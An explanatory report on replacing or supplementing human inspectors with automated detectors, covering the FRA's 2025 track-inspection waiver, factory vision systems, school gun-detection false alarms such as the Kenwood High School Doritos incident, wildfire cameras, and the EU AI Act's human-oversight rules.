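A track geometry car measures the distance between the rails (gauge), how far each rail dips or bends sideways, the difference in height between the two rails, and how quickly that difference changes along the track. Some systems have no crew of their own and ride on ordinary freight trains. Leffler notes in *FRA Greenlights Expanded Rail Track Tech Tests* that these systems can measure the track under the weight of a loaded train, which an inspector on foot cannot do.

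Inspectors walk the track or ride along it in a truck fitted with rail wheels, checking the parts that hold the rails in place and looking for anything that might hit a train. In a letter published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2025), twelve senators counted 17 kinds of safety problem besides track geometry that inspectors learn to look for, including broken ties (the crosspieces under the rails), missing spikes and obstructions. The railroads agree that automated inspection can't check everything, and the Association of American Railroads' *AAR ATI Waiver Request Fact Sheet* (2025) lists vegetation, turnouts (where one track branches from another) and frogs (where two rails cross) as things that people check best.

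On track, inspectors and automated detectors mostly look for different defects, whereas in baggage screening both look for the same items, such as knives. A geometry run can replace an inspector's visit to find a dip in the rail, but it detects a missing spike only once the rail has begun to move.

### What the railroads asked for and what they got

Federal rules require people to inspect most main track twice a week, except on slow, lightly used freight lines. In April 2025, the railroads asked to reduce this to twice a month wherever a track geometry system ran at least monthly (Gordon, 2025, *TGMS Waiver Petition*). The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA, 2025), which regulates rail safety, granted a narrower five-year waiver on 5 December 2025.

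| | Railroads' request | FRA's waiver |
|---|---|---|
| Visual inspections | Twice a month | Once a week |
| Automated geometry runs | Monthly | Monthly |
| Most geometry defects allowed per 100 miles tested | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Most severe defects allowed per 100 miles tested | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Return to two visits a week | After two months above a limit | From the next inspection week |
| Time limit for acting on a defect | 72 hours after the run (48 if severe) | 24 hours after notification (at once if severe) |

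The limits depend on the track's class, which sets the maximum train speed. A geometry defect counts if the track no longer meets the standard for its class, and it is severe if the track falls two or more classes short.

A trained person must review and validate the machine's findings, and staff must then verify each defect on site. The 24 hours begin only when the reviewer has validated the data. The FRA requires this review to be prompt but sets no deadline, so the delay depends partly on how long the review takes.

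For geometry defects, this is a form of alarm verification, but the person on the track has less power to dismiss an alarm than an airport screener. The railroads wanted to count only verified defects. Under the waiver, a finding counts unless a qualified reviewer sees from the machine's data that it is an error, such as a false gauge reading at a frog.

The rule matters because inspectors often cannot find the defects the machine reports. According to BMWED's *CSX-T Moves Forward with ATI Waiver Implementation* (2026), officials of the railroad CSX said inspectors who checked these defects on site could not find 33% of them. Some of those not found may be false alarms. In other cases, the rails may move apart under a heavy car and return after it passes, so the inspector measures track that looks sound.

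### The argument over the visits

The unions' strongest point is that railroads never needed permission to run more geometry cars. SMART-TD (2025), a union of train crews, told the FRA that the railroads already use the technology and were really asking to eliminate 75% of human inspections. Cardwell (2025), president of the track workers' union, rejected the claim that his union opposes geometry measurement. It wants more automated runs and the same number of human inspections. The railroads therefore need to show both that geometry cars find dips well and that the human inspections they would drop add little or cost more than they are worth.

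Norfolk Southern (2025) calculated that an inspection patrol travelling at 15 miles an hour takes the place of between 1.3 and 3 trains on a single-track line. At that speed, about a dozen ties pass the inspector every second, which makes the visual search hard. Patrols also expose inspectors to traffic. During the company's 18-month test, no required visual inspection found a broken rail. The signal system detected most of the few breaks, and equipment or staff doing other work found the rest. Ties rot over months or years, and X-ray equipment can find decay inside them. Storms cause most fallen trees and washouts, and railroads must still make special inspections after severe weather.

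This is a good case against relying on visits to find broken rails. The case is weaker for loose fasteners, worn switches and damaged joints, because Norfolk Southern did not report how many of those its visits found.

Both sides also cite figures that are less comparable than they sound. According to a court ruling that Gordon quotes, the automated system of another railroad, BNSF, found 200 defects for every one found by visual inspection. The track workers' union, BMWED, counted 2,560 defects found by people and 157 found by machines in the first month of reduced visits on BNSF's southern territory, a ratio of 16 to one in favor of people. The difference probably comes mostly from what each side counts. People find many kinds of defect, and in BMWED's earlier tally only 156 of the 7,142 defects found by BNSF's inspectors concerned geometry. The machines found 719 defects in that tally,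 so they were well ahead on geometry.

In the same tally, however, BNSF's inspectors found at least 42 severe geometry defects, and the machines found 10. The inspectors may have been on the track more often and seen sudden changes first. BMWED has an obvious interest in the result, but if its count of the railroad's filings is right, inspectors' visits help to find even the kind of defect the machines specialise in.

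BMWED also says that automated inspection can detect only 26% of track defects, while SMART-TD says it cannot detect 73% of the *types* of defect known to cause derailments. Neither figure is a share of derailments, so a defect type that causes one derailment in ten years counts the same as one that causes ten a year.

### What the test programmes showed

The evidence comes mainly from tests that large railroads began in 2018. On the test lines, geometry defects fell from 3.08 per 100 miles before the tests to 0.24 during them. The railroad association's own research company calculated this 92% drop, which the Reason Foundation's *Expanding automated track inspection can improve rail safety* cites as a reason to expand automated inspection. The Federal Railroad Administration (2021) reported that no derailment related to track geometry had occurred on the test lines.

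Each run gives the railroad a list of defects to repair, so the next run finds fewer. This drop is good evidence that frequent measurement and repair improve track geometry, but it is little evidence of the effect of fewer visual inspections. The FRA noted in its decision letter that several of the railroads never reduced visual inspections below the legal minimum during the tests.

Norfolk Southern did reduce them, on 1,042 miles of track between Norfolk, Virginia, and Portsmouth, Ohio:

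| Phase | Length | Required visits | Geometry defects per 100 miles | Share of defects in switches and crossings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 3 months | Twice a week | 0.11 | 75% |
| II | 3 months | Once a week | 0.04 | 81% |
| III | 12 months | Twice a month | 0.02 | 89% |

At three geometry runs a month, the minimum in the test, these rates correspond to about ten defects in the first phase, four in the second and eight in the third. Chance could explain the difference between the first two phases, but probably not the difference between the first and the third. The company ran its machines at least three times as often as the waiver requires, so the result may not hold for monthly runs.

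Norfolk Southern takes the last column as a sign that inspectors used their freed-up time to examine switches and crossings more thoroughly. But the share would also rise if they found fewer defects on ordinary track because they inspected it less often. Defect counts for each location would distinguish the two explanations, but the company gave only percentages.

Its best evidence comes from government inspectors at the FRA, who examined the test lines independently and found fewer visible defects as the test went on. Their count does not depend on how often the company's inspectors went out, so the decline is much harder to explain by the company inspecting less often. But there were no comparison lines, so the decline could also have come from extra maintenance on track that everyone knew was under test.

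In October 2024, the Federal Railroad Administration (2024) described geometry measurement as no substitute for visual inspection. Fourteen months later, it granted a waiver that let railroads halve the frequency of visual inspections. It did so partly to collect missing data, without concluding that the tests had proved the change safe, and will decide after the first year whether to allow further reductions. Under an older waiver, from the 1970s, the Long Island Rail Road has inspected its track visually once a week and run a crewed geometry car every quarter.

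### Would the agency notice what people no longer find?

Only defects found by machines count towards the limits that bring back the second weekly inspection. Railroads must report what their inspectors find, such as loose bolts or broken ties, but these defects don't bring back the second inspection, however many there are.

A limit on visually found defects would not solve the problem by itself, because the count hardly depends on how often people look. Suppose 100 new visible defects appear on a stretch of track each week, they stay until someone finds them, and each inspection finds half of those present. Once the numbers settle:

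| | Two visits a week | One visit a week |
|---|---|---|
| Defects found per week | 100 | 100 |
| Average number on the track and not yet found | 75 | 150 |
| Average time until someone finds a defect | 5 days | 10½ days |

The track has twice as many undetected defects, but the number found each week is the same. In the first four weeks after the change, the weekly report would even look better, because inspectors would find about 350 defects instead of 400 while undetected defects accumulated. According to BMWED, Union Pacific's inspectors found 645 defects in the period before its waiver and about 610 in the first month under it. Such a decrease could mean that the track improved, that inspectors looked less, or neither.

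The machine can detect some of these defects indirectly. Norfolk Southern argues that rotten ties and weak ground shift the rails slightly, and that its system detects this. That should work for slow decay, but a rise in geometry defects would be a late warning. A tree on the line would never appear in the figures.

The limits are also loose. In April 2026, before the waiver began at CSX, its machines found 60 geometry defects in 26,730 miles of testing, or 0.22 per 100 miles. That rate could rise almost ninefold before the second visit was reinstated. CSX also reports its 40 subdivisions as a single group. If they were all the same size and one had 20 defects per 100 miles while the rest stayed at 0.22, the average would be 0.71, well within the limit.

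In the same month, CSX's inspectors found 252 defects in 56,989 miles, and none was a geometry defect. People and machines found entirely different defects, so more machine runs could not have directly made up for missing any of the 252.

Inspections by someone else would give a better measure. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) can compare its own inspectors' findings with the railroad's and suspend the waiver if they differ significantly, though it has not set a figure for what counts as significant. The FRA's *Track Inspection Time Study* already used four years of defects found by government inspectors as an indication of what company inspectors fail to find. Sending a second inspector over a random sample of track each month would give a running estimate of missed defects. The agency could also keep two visits a week on randomly chosen subdivisions for comparison. Currently, the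 railroads choose which lines enter the waiver, and their annual reports compare each of those lines only with its own past.

The FRA also requires reports of all derailments on these lines. Derailments are the most important outcome, but they are rare and have many causes, so a moderate increase in risk could take years to detect.

### Since the waiver took effect

Union Pacific began using the waiver on 29 March 2026 and BNSF on its southern territory on 5 April, followed by CSX on 1 July and Norfolk Southern in August. CSX's notice covered about 4,500 miles of track, including most of its east coast route. The company declined to collect the optional data that a railroad can use to try to show that the waiver leads to earlier repairs, fewer injuries or more efficient operation. If most railroads do the same, the FRA will have little evidence for those claims when it reviews the first year.

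The Norfolk Southern line through Altoona, Pennsylvania, came under the waiver on 2 August. The Altoona Mirror's *Norfolk Southern* (2026) reports four derailments just west of the city this year, two of them after that date, on 11 August and 23 October. The railroad says that it has not reduced visual inspections in the region and uses the automated runs only as a supplement. If so, neither these derailments nor a year without any would be evidence about the effect of fewer visual inspections.

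The derailment of a GO Transit commuter train outside Toronto's Union Station on 2 February 2026 is a warning against assuming that people reliably find the defects that only they can see. *Overreliance on visual inspections may have contributed to GO train derailment* (Loriggio, 2026) describes a report by the transit agency Metrolinx, which found that screws across nine consecutive ties were loose, missing or degraded. The fastenings could not hold the rail, which shifted about 3.5 centimetres. Inspectors visit the track to find defects such as loose screws. A geometry car might have measured the shift, but only if it had passed after the rail began to move and before the train derailed.

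Some members of Congress want to settle the matter by law. The proposed Secure Tracks Act would require two visits a week. An amendment by Representative Titus would prohibit waivers for any alternative method that fails to detect every defect the rules recognise as unsafe. No single method, including human inspection, would detect them all.

### Inspection in factories

Factories have gone further than railways in replacing people, mainly where parts are identical, defects are well defined and a false alarm costs little. In bottling plants, the clearest case, cameras check tens of thousands of empty bottles an hour, and the machine pushes suspect ones off the line. No person could inspect bottles that fast, and throwing away a good one costs only a few cents.

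Circuit boards are worth more, so manufacturers often use alarm verification. A camera system compares each board with how it should look, and an operator examines the spots the system marks and decides which are real defects. The operator keeps good boards from being scrapped but, unlike the Siemens workers in the earlier experiment, doesn't check what the camera passed.

Makers of injectable drugs have a formal way of deciding whether a camera is good enough to replace people. In a method that Knapp and Kushner published in 1980, inspectors examine the same set of vials many times, and each vial's rejection probability is the share of inspections in which they reject it. These probabilities are close to a POD curve with a separate point for each vial. Vials that people reject at least 70% of the time form the "reject zone". The machine then inspects the same set and has to reject the vials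 in that zone at least as often as the people did. Comparing the machine with real inspectors instead of with perfection seems fair, but a machine can pass even if it misses every faint particle that people usually miss.

Companies seldom publish hit rates from working production lines, so most recent measurements come from tests on stored photographs. In the 2026 tests described earlier, detectors' scores fell sharply when the photographs' colouring or the kind of product changed, so the bottling plant's arrangement may not work as well elsewhere.

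Factories can test their inspection machines more easily than airports or railways can. Bottling plants regularly send bottles with known defects down the line, and if the machine misses one, staff can stop production and recheck the bottles that have passed since the last successful test. A railway can't deliberately loosen the screws on its ties to test its inspections.

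## Camera surveillance and the requirement that a person confirm an alarm

Camera feeds run continuously and nobody can watch every camera, so a detector on a camera network seldom takes over work that a person was doing. Baltimore County Public Schools, in Maryland, runs gun-detection software on more than 7,000 cameras, according to its *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). The school system could never have paid people to watch that many, so most of this searching didn't happen before.

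If nobody is watching a camera, even a mediocre detector will find things that would otherwise be missed. But it will also raise false alarms that would not otherwise have happened, and one of them ended with armed police handcuffing four teenagers who had been eating crisps.

### What operators see

*Looking for trouble* (Stainer, Scott-Brown and Tatler, 2013) cites a survey of 11 control rooms in which each operator was responsible for between 27 and 520 cameras. It also describes an experiment by Tickner and Poulton in which people watching prison cameras detected 83% of suspicious events with four monitors, 84% with nine and 64% with 16.

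A manager might still prefer 16 monitors, because if every camera shows the same number of events, someone who detects 64% of them on 16 monitors catches about a third more events than someone who detects 84% on nine. The number of screens may also matter less than how much there is to see on them, so several quiet car parks may be easier to watch than one crowded square. Hodgetts, Vachon and colleagues, in *See no evil*, report a later experiment in which people detected less when there was more to look at, whether it was in one scene or spread over several.

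Operators may hardly use the wall of screens. Stainer and colleagues tracked the eyes of two police operators in Dundee. The wall had 47 monitors showing about 100 cameras, and each operator also had their own monitor, on which they could call up any camera. In every session, both spent more than 90% of their time looking at their own monitor. One of them never looked at the wall in two of the three sessions.

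Two operators who each watch one view at a time see about 2% of 100 cameras at any moment. They do better than that figure suggests because they know where to look. The two operators recorded here watched nightclubs closely at night and seldom in the morning. The recordings cover only 90 minutes in one control room, but this strategy can clearly miss trouble in places where nobody expects it. Hodgetts and colleagues add that operators' choices also reflect prejudice, for instance against young men in hooded tops. A detector that processes every feed could catch some of what operators miss, provided that someone can describe the target well enough to train it, which is easier for a gun than for suspicious behaviour.

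### When to leave a view

Software can also help without looking for the target at all. Deza, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Allocation Aid for Visual Search*, built an aid that tells people when they have searched a view for long enough. They first measured how well volunteers could detect a person, and a weapon in that person's hands, after different viewing times. They then fitted a curve in which d′ rises quickly and levels off:

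d′(*t*) = α(1 − e<sup>−β*t*</sup>)

Here *t* is the viewing time, α is the highest d′ the searcher will reach, and β sets how fast d′ rises to that level. If β is 1 per second, d′ reaches 63% of its maximum after one second, 86% after two and 95% after three, so a fourth second adds very little.

The aid uses an eye tracker to estimate a searcher's progress from the time spent, the number of eye movements and the parts of the image they have looked at. When all three estimates are near their maximum, a red "Explore" sign changes to a green "Move On". A searcher who asks to move on before then briefly sees a map of the cluttered areas still to be searched.

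Eighteen volunteers used the aid on simulated aerial views, half of which contained a person. Their average search time fell from 2.88 to 1.94 seconds, with no significant change in hits or false alarms. The paper's statistical test gives a saving of only 0.31 seconds, which doesn't match these averages. But the volunteers completed only 7% more views in 20 minutes. Each view took about 22 seconds, so searching took up little of the time, and most of the rest was presumably spent recording answers.

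Only the camera moved in these views. On a live street feed, "Move On" would mean only that there was probably nothing to see a moment ago, so the aid is better suited to aerial photographs. Deza and colleagues expect the method to work with rarer targets but haven't tested this.

### The alarm at Kenwood High School

Baltimore County's schools turned to camera software partly because metal detectors were hard to staff and cost about $132,000 per entrance, according to WYPR's *Baltimore County schools roll out new gun detection system this week* (2023). They bought a product from Omnilert, a Virginia company. When the software flags a possible gun, Omnilert's staff look at the image and decide whether to forward it. The school system's safety staff then validate or cancel the alert, and notify the police only if they validate it. Principals also receive the alerts, but only for information.

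On the evening of 20 October 2025, a 16-year-old student who had a bag of Doritos was sitting outside Kenwood High School with three friends after football practice.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | The software flags an object in the student's hand, and Omnilert issues an alert |
| 7:05–7:06 pm | Two school safety officials and a police representative review the images and cancel the alert |
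| 7:17 pm | The principal, unaware of the cancellation, reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 pm | The first officer arrives, expecting a suspicious person with a weapon |

*School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) reports, from the lawsuit that the four students filed in November 2026, that eight officers ran towards them, several with guns drawn. The officers ordered the students to their knees, handcuffed them, searched them and found no weapon.

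The human check on this alert worked. Three people looked at the pictures and cancelled the alert within two minutes, 11 minutes before the principal acted. The failure was in communicating the cancellation to the other people who had received the alert. Maryland's inspector general for education investigated, and The Banner reports that the principal had opened the alert from a text message, paused the video and enlarged the image. On a phone, enlarging the image can make a user miss the cancellation message. The principal noticed it only after the police had cleared the school grounds.

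Fifteen people received the alert, five in the school system and ten in the police department. The district has had thousands of alerts since 2023. If each went to 15 people, 2,000 alerts would give 30,000 chances for someone to act on one that had already been cancelled. One such mistake is not surprising, even among careful people. The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people get the alerts, using Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and holding training twice a year, and the district accepted these recommendations. Investigators could not verify that staff had been trained before the system went live, because the district produced no attendance records.

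Omnilert and the school system both said the technology had worked as intended. Omnilert attributed the error to the lighting, the bag's colouring and the way the student held it, according to Campus Safety's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun by Maryland High School AI Security* (2025). The inspector general attributed it to the movement and position of the student's hand. The student, who says the police showed him the image, told The Banner that it "looked like a bag of chips".

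"Worked as intended" fairly describes a detector that has a low threshold and relies on people to reject its mistakes, but it is less reassuring about the first people to review the image. Omnilert's staff had seen it and forwarded it, so two sets of reviewers disagreed about the same picture. A reviewer at the company has good reason to forward anything doubtful, because dismissing a real gun could lead to deaths, while someone else deals with a false alarm.

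The student and his friends are Black, and his grandfather suspects racial bias. The inspector general found no evidence of it and noted that the software does not take race into account. But such software can still raise more false alarms about some groups than others, so testing for bias would require comparing false-alarm rates between groups.

### How many alarms are real?

*What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) gives the inspector general's figures for two years of use. Omnilert's monitoring service filtered out 96% of the objects its software flagged. Fewer than 1% of the alerts it passed on to the schools required a call to the police. If both figures cover the same period, 10,000 flags would lead to about 400 alerts and fewer than four police calls. Signal detection theory predicts something like this for any detector whose targets are this rare. The students claim in their lawsuit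 that more than 99% of the alerts were false, which is a slight overstatement because some involved replica weapons or other objects worth checking.

These numbers are the best argument for having people confirm alarms. Without that check, police would have responded to thousands of false alarms at Baltimore County's schools.

The figures don't include guns the software missed, because nobody reviews the footage it doesn't flag. In January 2025, a student shot and killed a 16-year-old girl at Antioch High School in Nashville, which also used Omnilert. According to Matthews, an injured student's lawsuit alleges that the system was running but did not detect the handgun before the first shots. It also accuses the company of failing to disclose how much detection depends on camera position, lighting and distance. No court has ruled on these claims. Requiring a person to confirm each alarm would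 not have helped, because there was no alarm.

### A clarinet in Florida

Human confirmation failed at a middle school in Oviedo, Florida, on 9 December 2025. ZeroEyes software flagged a student in camouflage clothing who was holding a clarinet. WKMG News 6's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet, put a Seminole County* (2025) quotes the police report's description of an object held "in the position of a shouldered rifle". According to Reason's *Brickbat* (2025), human reviewers confirmed the threat and alerted the police, and the school went into lockdown. Zalaznick's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* reports that while an officer was searching classrooms, dispatchers looked more closely at the image and told him that the rifle might be a band instrument.

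The reviewers and the dispatchers saw the same picture. The dispatchers may have judged it better because they had more time, or because an officer had by then found nobody with a gun. Tyndall Air Force Base, which also uses ZeroEyes, acknowledges that the software can mistake tools for firearms and leaves the final decision to a person. That safeguard works only as well as the person can tell a gun from a clarinet in a poor picture, under time pressure. A company could measure this ability by mixing staged clips of guns and harmless objects into the real alerts, as airports do with planted images, and could publish the results.

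Official reviews have so far produced little of this kind. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1250*, which records the Kenwood case, also mentions a second reported false alert from Omnilert, in November 2025 at Parkville High, another Baltimore County school. Maryland's school safety agency is doing a two-year study of weapon detection, and in the first year it documented which systems schools use. According to MCSS (2025), the agency's interim report, publications from the study will leave out information about individual schools and school systems, so parents will not be able to compare one district's false alarms with another's.

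### Smoke and missing people

Fire-watch cameras use the same kind of arrangement and have a much better record. The cameras stand on hilltops, software scans their images for smoke, and people check its alarms. In California, the state fire agency's dispatch centres began using such software in 2023 on a network of more than 1,000 cameras. *Time* magazine reported that in the first two months the software identified 77 fires before anyone phoned the emergency number.

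Govil, Welch and colleagues (2020) report in *Preliminary Results from a Wildfire Detection System Using Deep Learning on Remote Camera Images* that an earlier system in southern California usually detected smoke within 15 minutes of ignition and raised, on average, less than one false alarm per camera per day. With 1,000 cameras, that could mean nearly 1,000 false alarms a day. If each takes ten seconds to dismiss, dismissing them all would take less than three hours of work, shared among many dispatchers.

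A false-alarm rate that would be intolerable for a gun detector is acceptable for a camera system that looks for smoke. The person checking an alarm can zoom in, or wait a minute to see whether the patch keeps rising like smoke or drifts away like dust. Sending a fire engine to a false alarm wastes a trip but frightens nobody. Fires that the software misses also come to light, because people still phone in the fires they see. The public is in effect an independent second reader, and a report from either the software or a caller is enough to raise the alarm.

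The 77 fires show that the software was sometimes faster than the public, but not how much less land burned as a result. To measure that, researchers would need to compare similar areas with and without the software, or at least estimate how far each fire would have spread before the first call.

Searches for missing people have some of the same advantages. Gotovac and colleagues (2020) had Croatian rescue experts look for people in drone photographs from simulated missions. The software found a larger share of the people than an expert did, and experts were more accurate when the software had already marked the photographs. In 2021, mountain rescuers in south-east Poland used similar software to find a 65-year-old man with Alzheimer's disease after more than 24 hours outdoors. Loading and processing 121 photographs from the flight that had passed over him, and checking the marks, took less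 than six minutes.

One rescue doesn't show how often such software misses someone, and a miss matters more here than in fire-watching. If a team crosses an area off its map because the software marked nothing, nobody may go back there. A false mark takes only a few seconds to check, so it makes sense to set the threshold very low.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires makers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias.

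A stricter rule covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a street camera against a list of wanted people. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover systems that only check whether someone is who they claim to be, such as passport gates. EU or national law can also waive the rule for policing, border control, migration and asylum where that law considers two confirmations disproportionate. This exception is large because it covers the uses in which a false match can lead to detention.

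Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments agreed in 2026, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, including biometric identification. For AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover, such as machinery, the date is now 2 August 2028.

Two confirmations would probably help less than two independent checks. Both people look at the same two faces, which the software picked out because they look alike, so if one person wrongly confirms a match, the other is likely to as well. In Berger and colleagues' simulations, even people who had not seen the AI's answer often made the same mistakes. The Act requires separate verification but does not require hiding the first person's decision from the second, though this would take almost no effort.

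The provision on automation bias is even weaker. Awareness of a bias is easy to teach and certify, but there is little evidence that it changes what people see. In the mammogram experiments, neither experience nor strong warnings reliably protected people from automation bias.

Omnilert's software flags objects and does not identify people, so the two-person rule would not apply to it even in Europe. If the rule had applied at Kenwood, it would have forbidden the police response, because nobody with the authority to confirm the alert had done so. But the school system's own procedure already ruled out that response, and the police came anyway. A confirmation requirement protects people only if unconfirmed alerts cannot reach the police another way.

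### Can people do what the rule assumes?

Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that call for people to oversee the algorithms governments use in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues from the experimental evidence that people mostly can't tell when an algorithm is wrong, although the policies assume they can. People accept bad advice, reject good advice, and often make the result worse by intervening. A rule that relies on them therefore gives false reassurance and lets a government adopt a faulty system on the grounds that someone is watching it.

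He proposes to reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that people can oversee it as the policy claims. The public could then review the proposal and reject it.

The evidence on baggage and mammograms mostly supports Green, but confirming a camera alarm is often an easier task. The reviewer looks at one enlarged image and answers one question about a familiar kind of object. The Kenwood reviewers judged their alarm correctly within two minutes, and dispatchers can tell most fog from smoke. People do badly when the image is ambiguous or the target is faint, and they can do nothing about targets that raise no alarm. Green's demand for evidence fits these mixed results better than a blanket claim that oversight fails. A fire agency could probably supply that evidence from its existing records. A school system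 would need to know how often its reviewers confirm false alarms, such as one set off by a clarinet.

### Who takes the blame?

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish objects that when an automated system fails, the nearest person takes the blame, even if that person had little control over what happened, while the technology and its makers escape blame. She compares the system's human operator to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots had to fly by hand in conditions for which automation had left them with little practice. Much of the public discussion was about the pilots' mistakes.

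The Kenwood case fits this in part. The company and the district said that the technology had worked, and the main remedy was to retrain staff. But the principal had some control and could have phoned the safety office before contacting the police officer. The alert's design made the mistake easier, though not inevitable. The blame has also fallen on more than one person. *Omnilert*, a page by the students' lawyers at the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, lists the company, the county, the school board, and individual school and police officials among the defendants.

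Defenders of human confirmation can accept Elish's point about unfair blame and still want a person to confirm alarms. Unlike software, a person who orders an armed response can explain the decision, face questions about it and lose their job over it. A person can also stop an action for a reason no designer foresaw, such as knowing that the school band practises on Tuesdays.

But the person who can stop an action need not be the one who answers for the system. Stopping an action requires someone on duty with a clear picture and enough time to look at it. The official who bought the system, accepted its threshold and decided who receives its alerts could answer for it. Holding that official responsible for false alarms would encourage choices that reduce them, whereas blaming whoever was on shift mostly teaches the next person to forward every doubtful alert.

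A court may soon have to consider a remedy similar to Green's. The Kenwood students want damages and an order barring the county and its schools from using Omnilert's gun detector, or anything comparable, until they have adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff.
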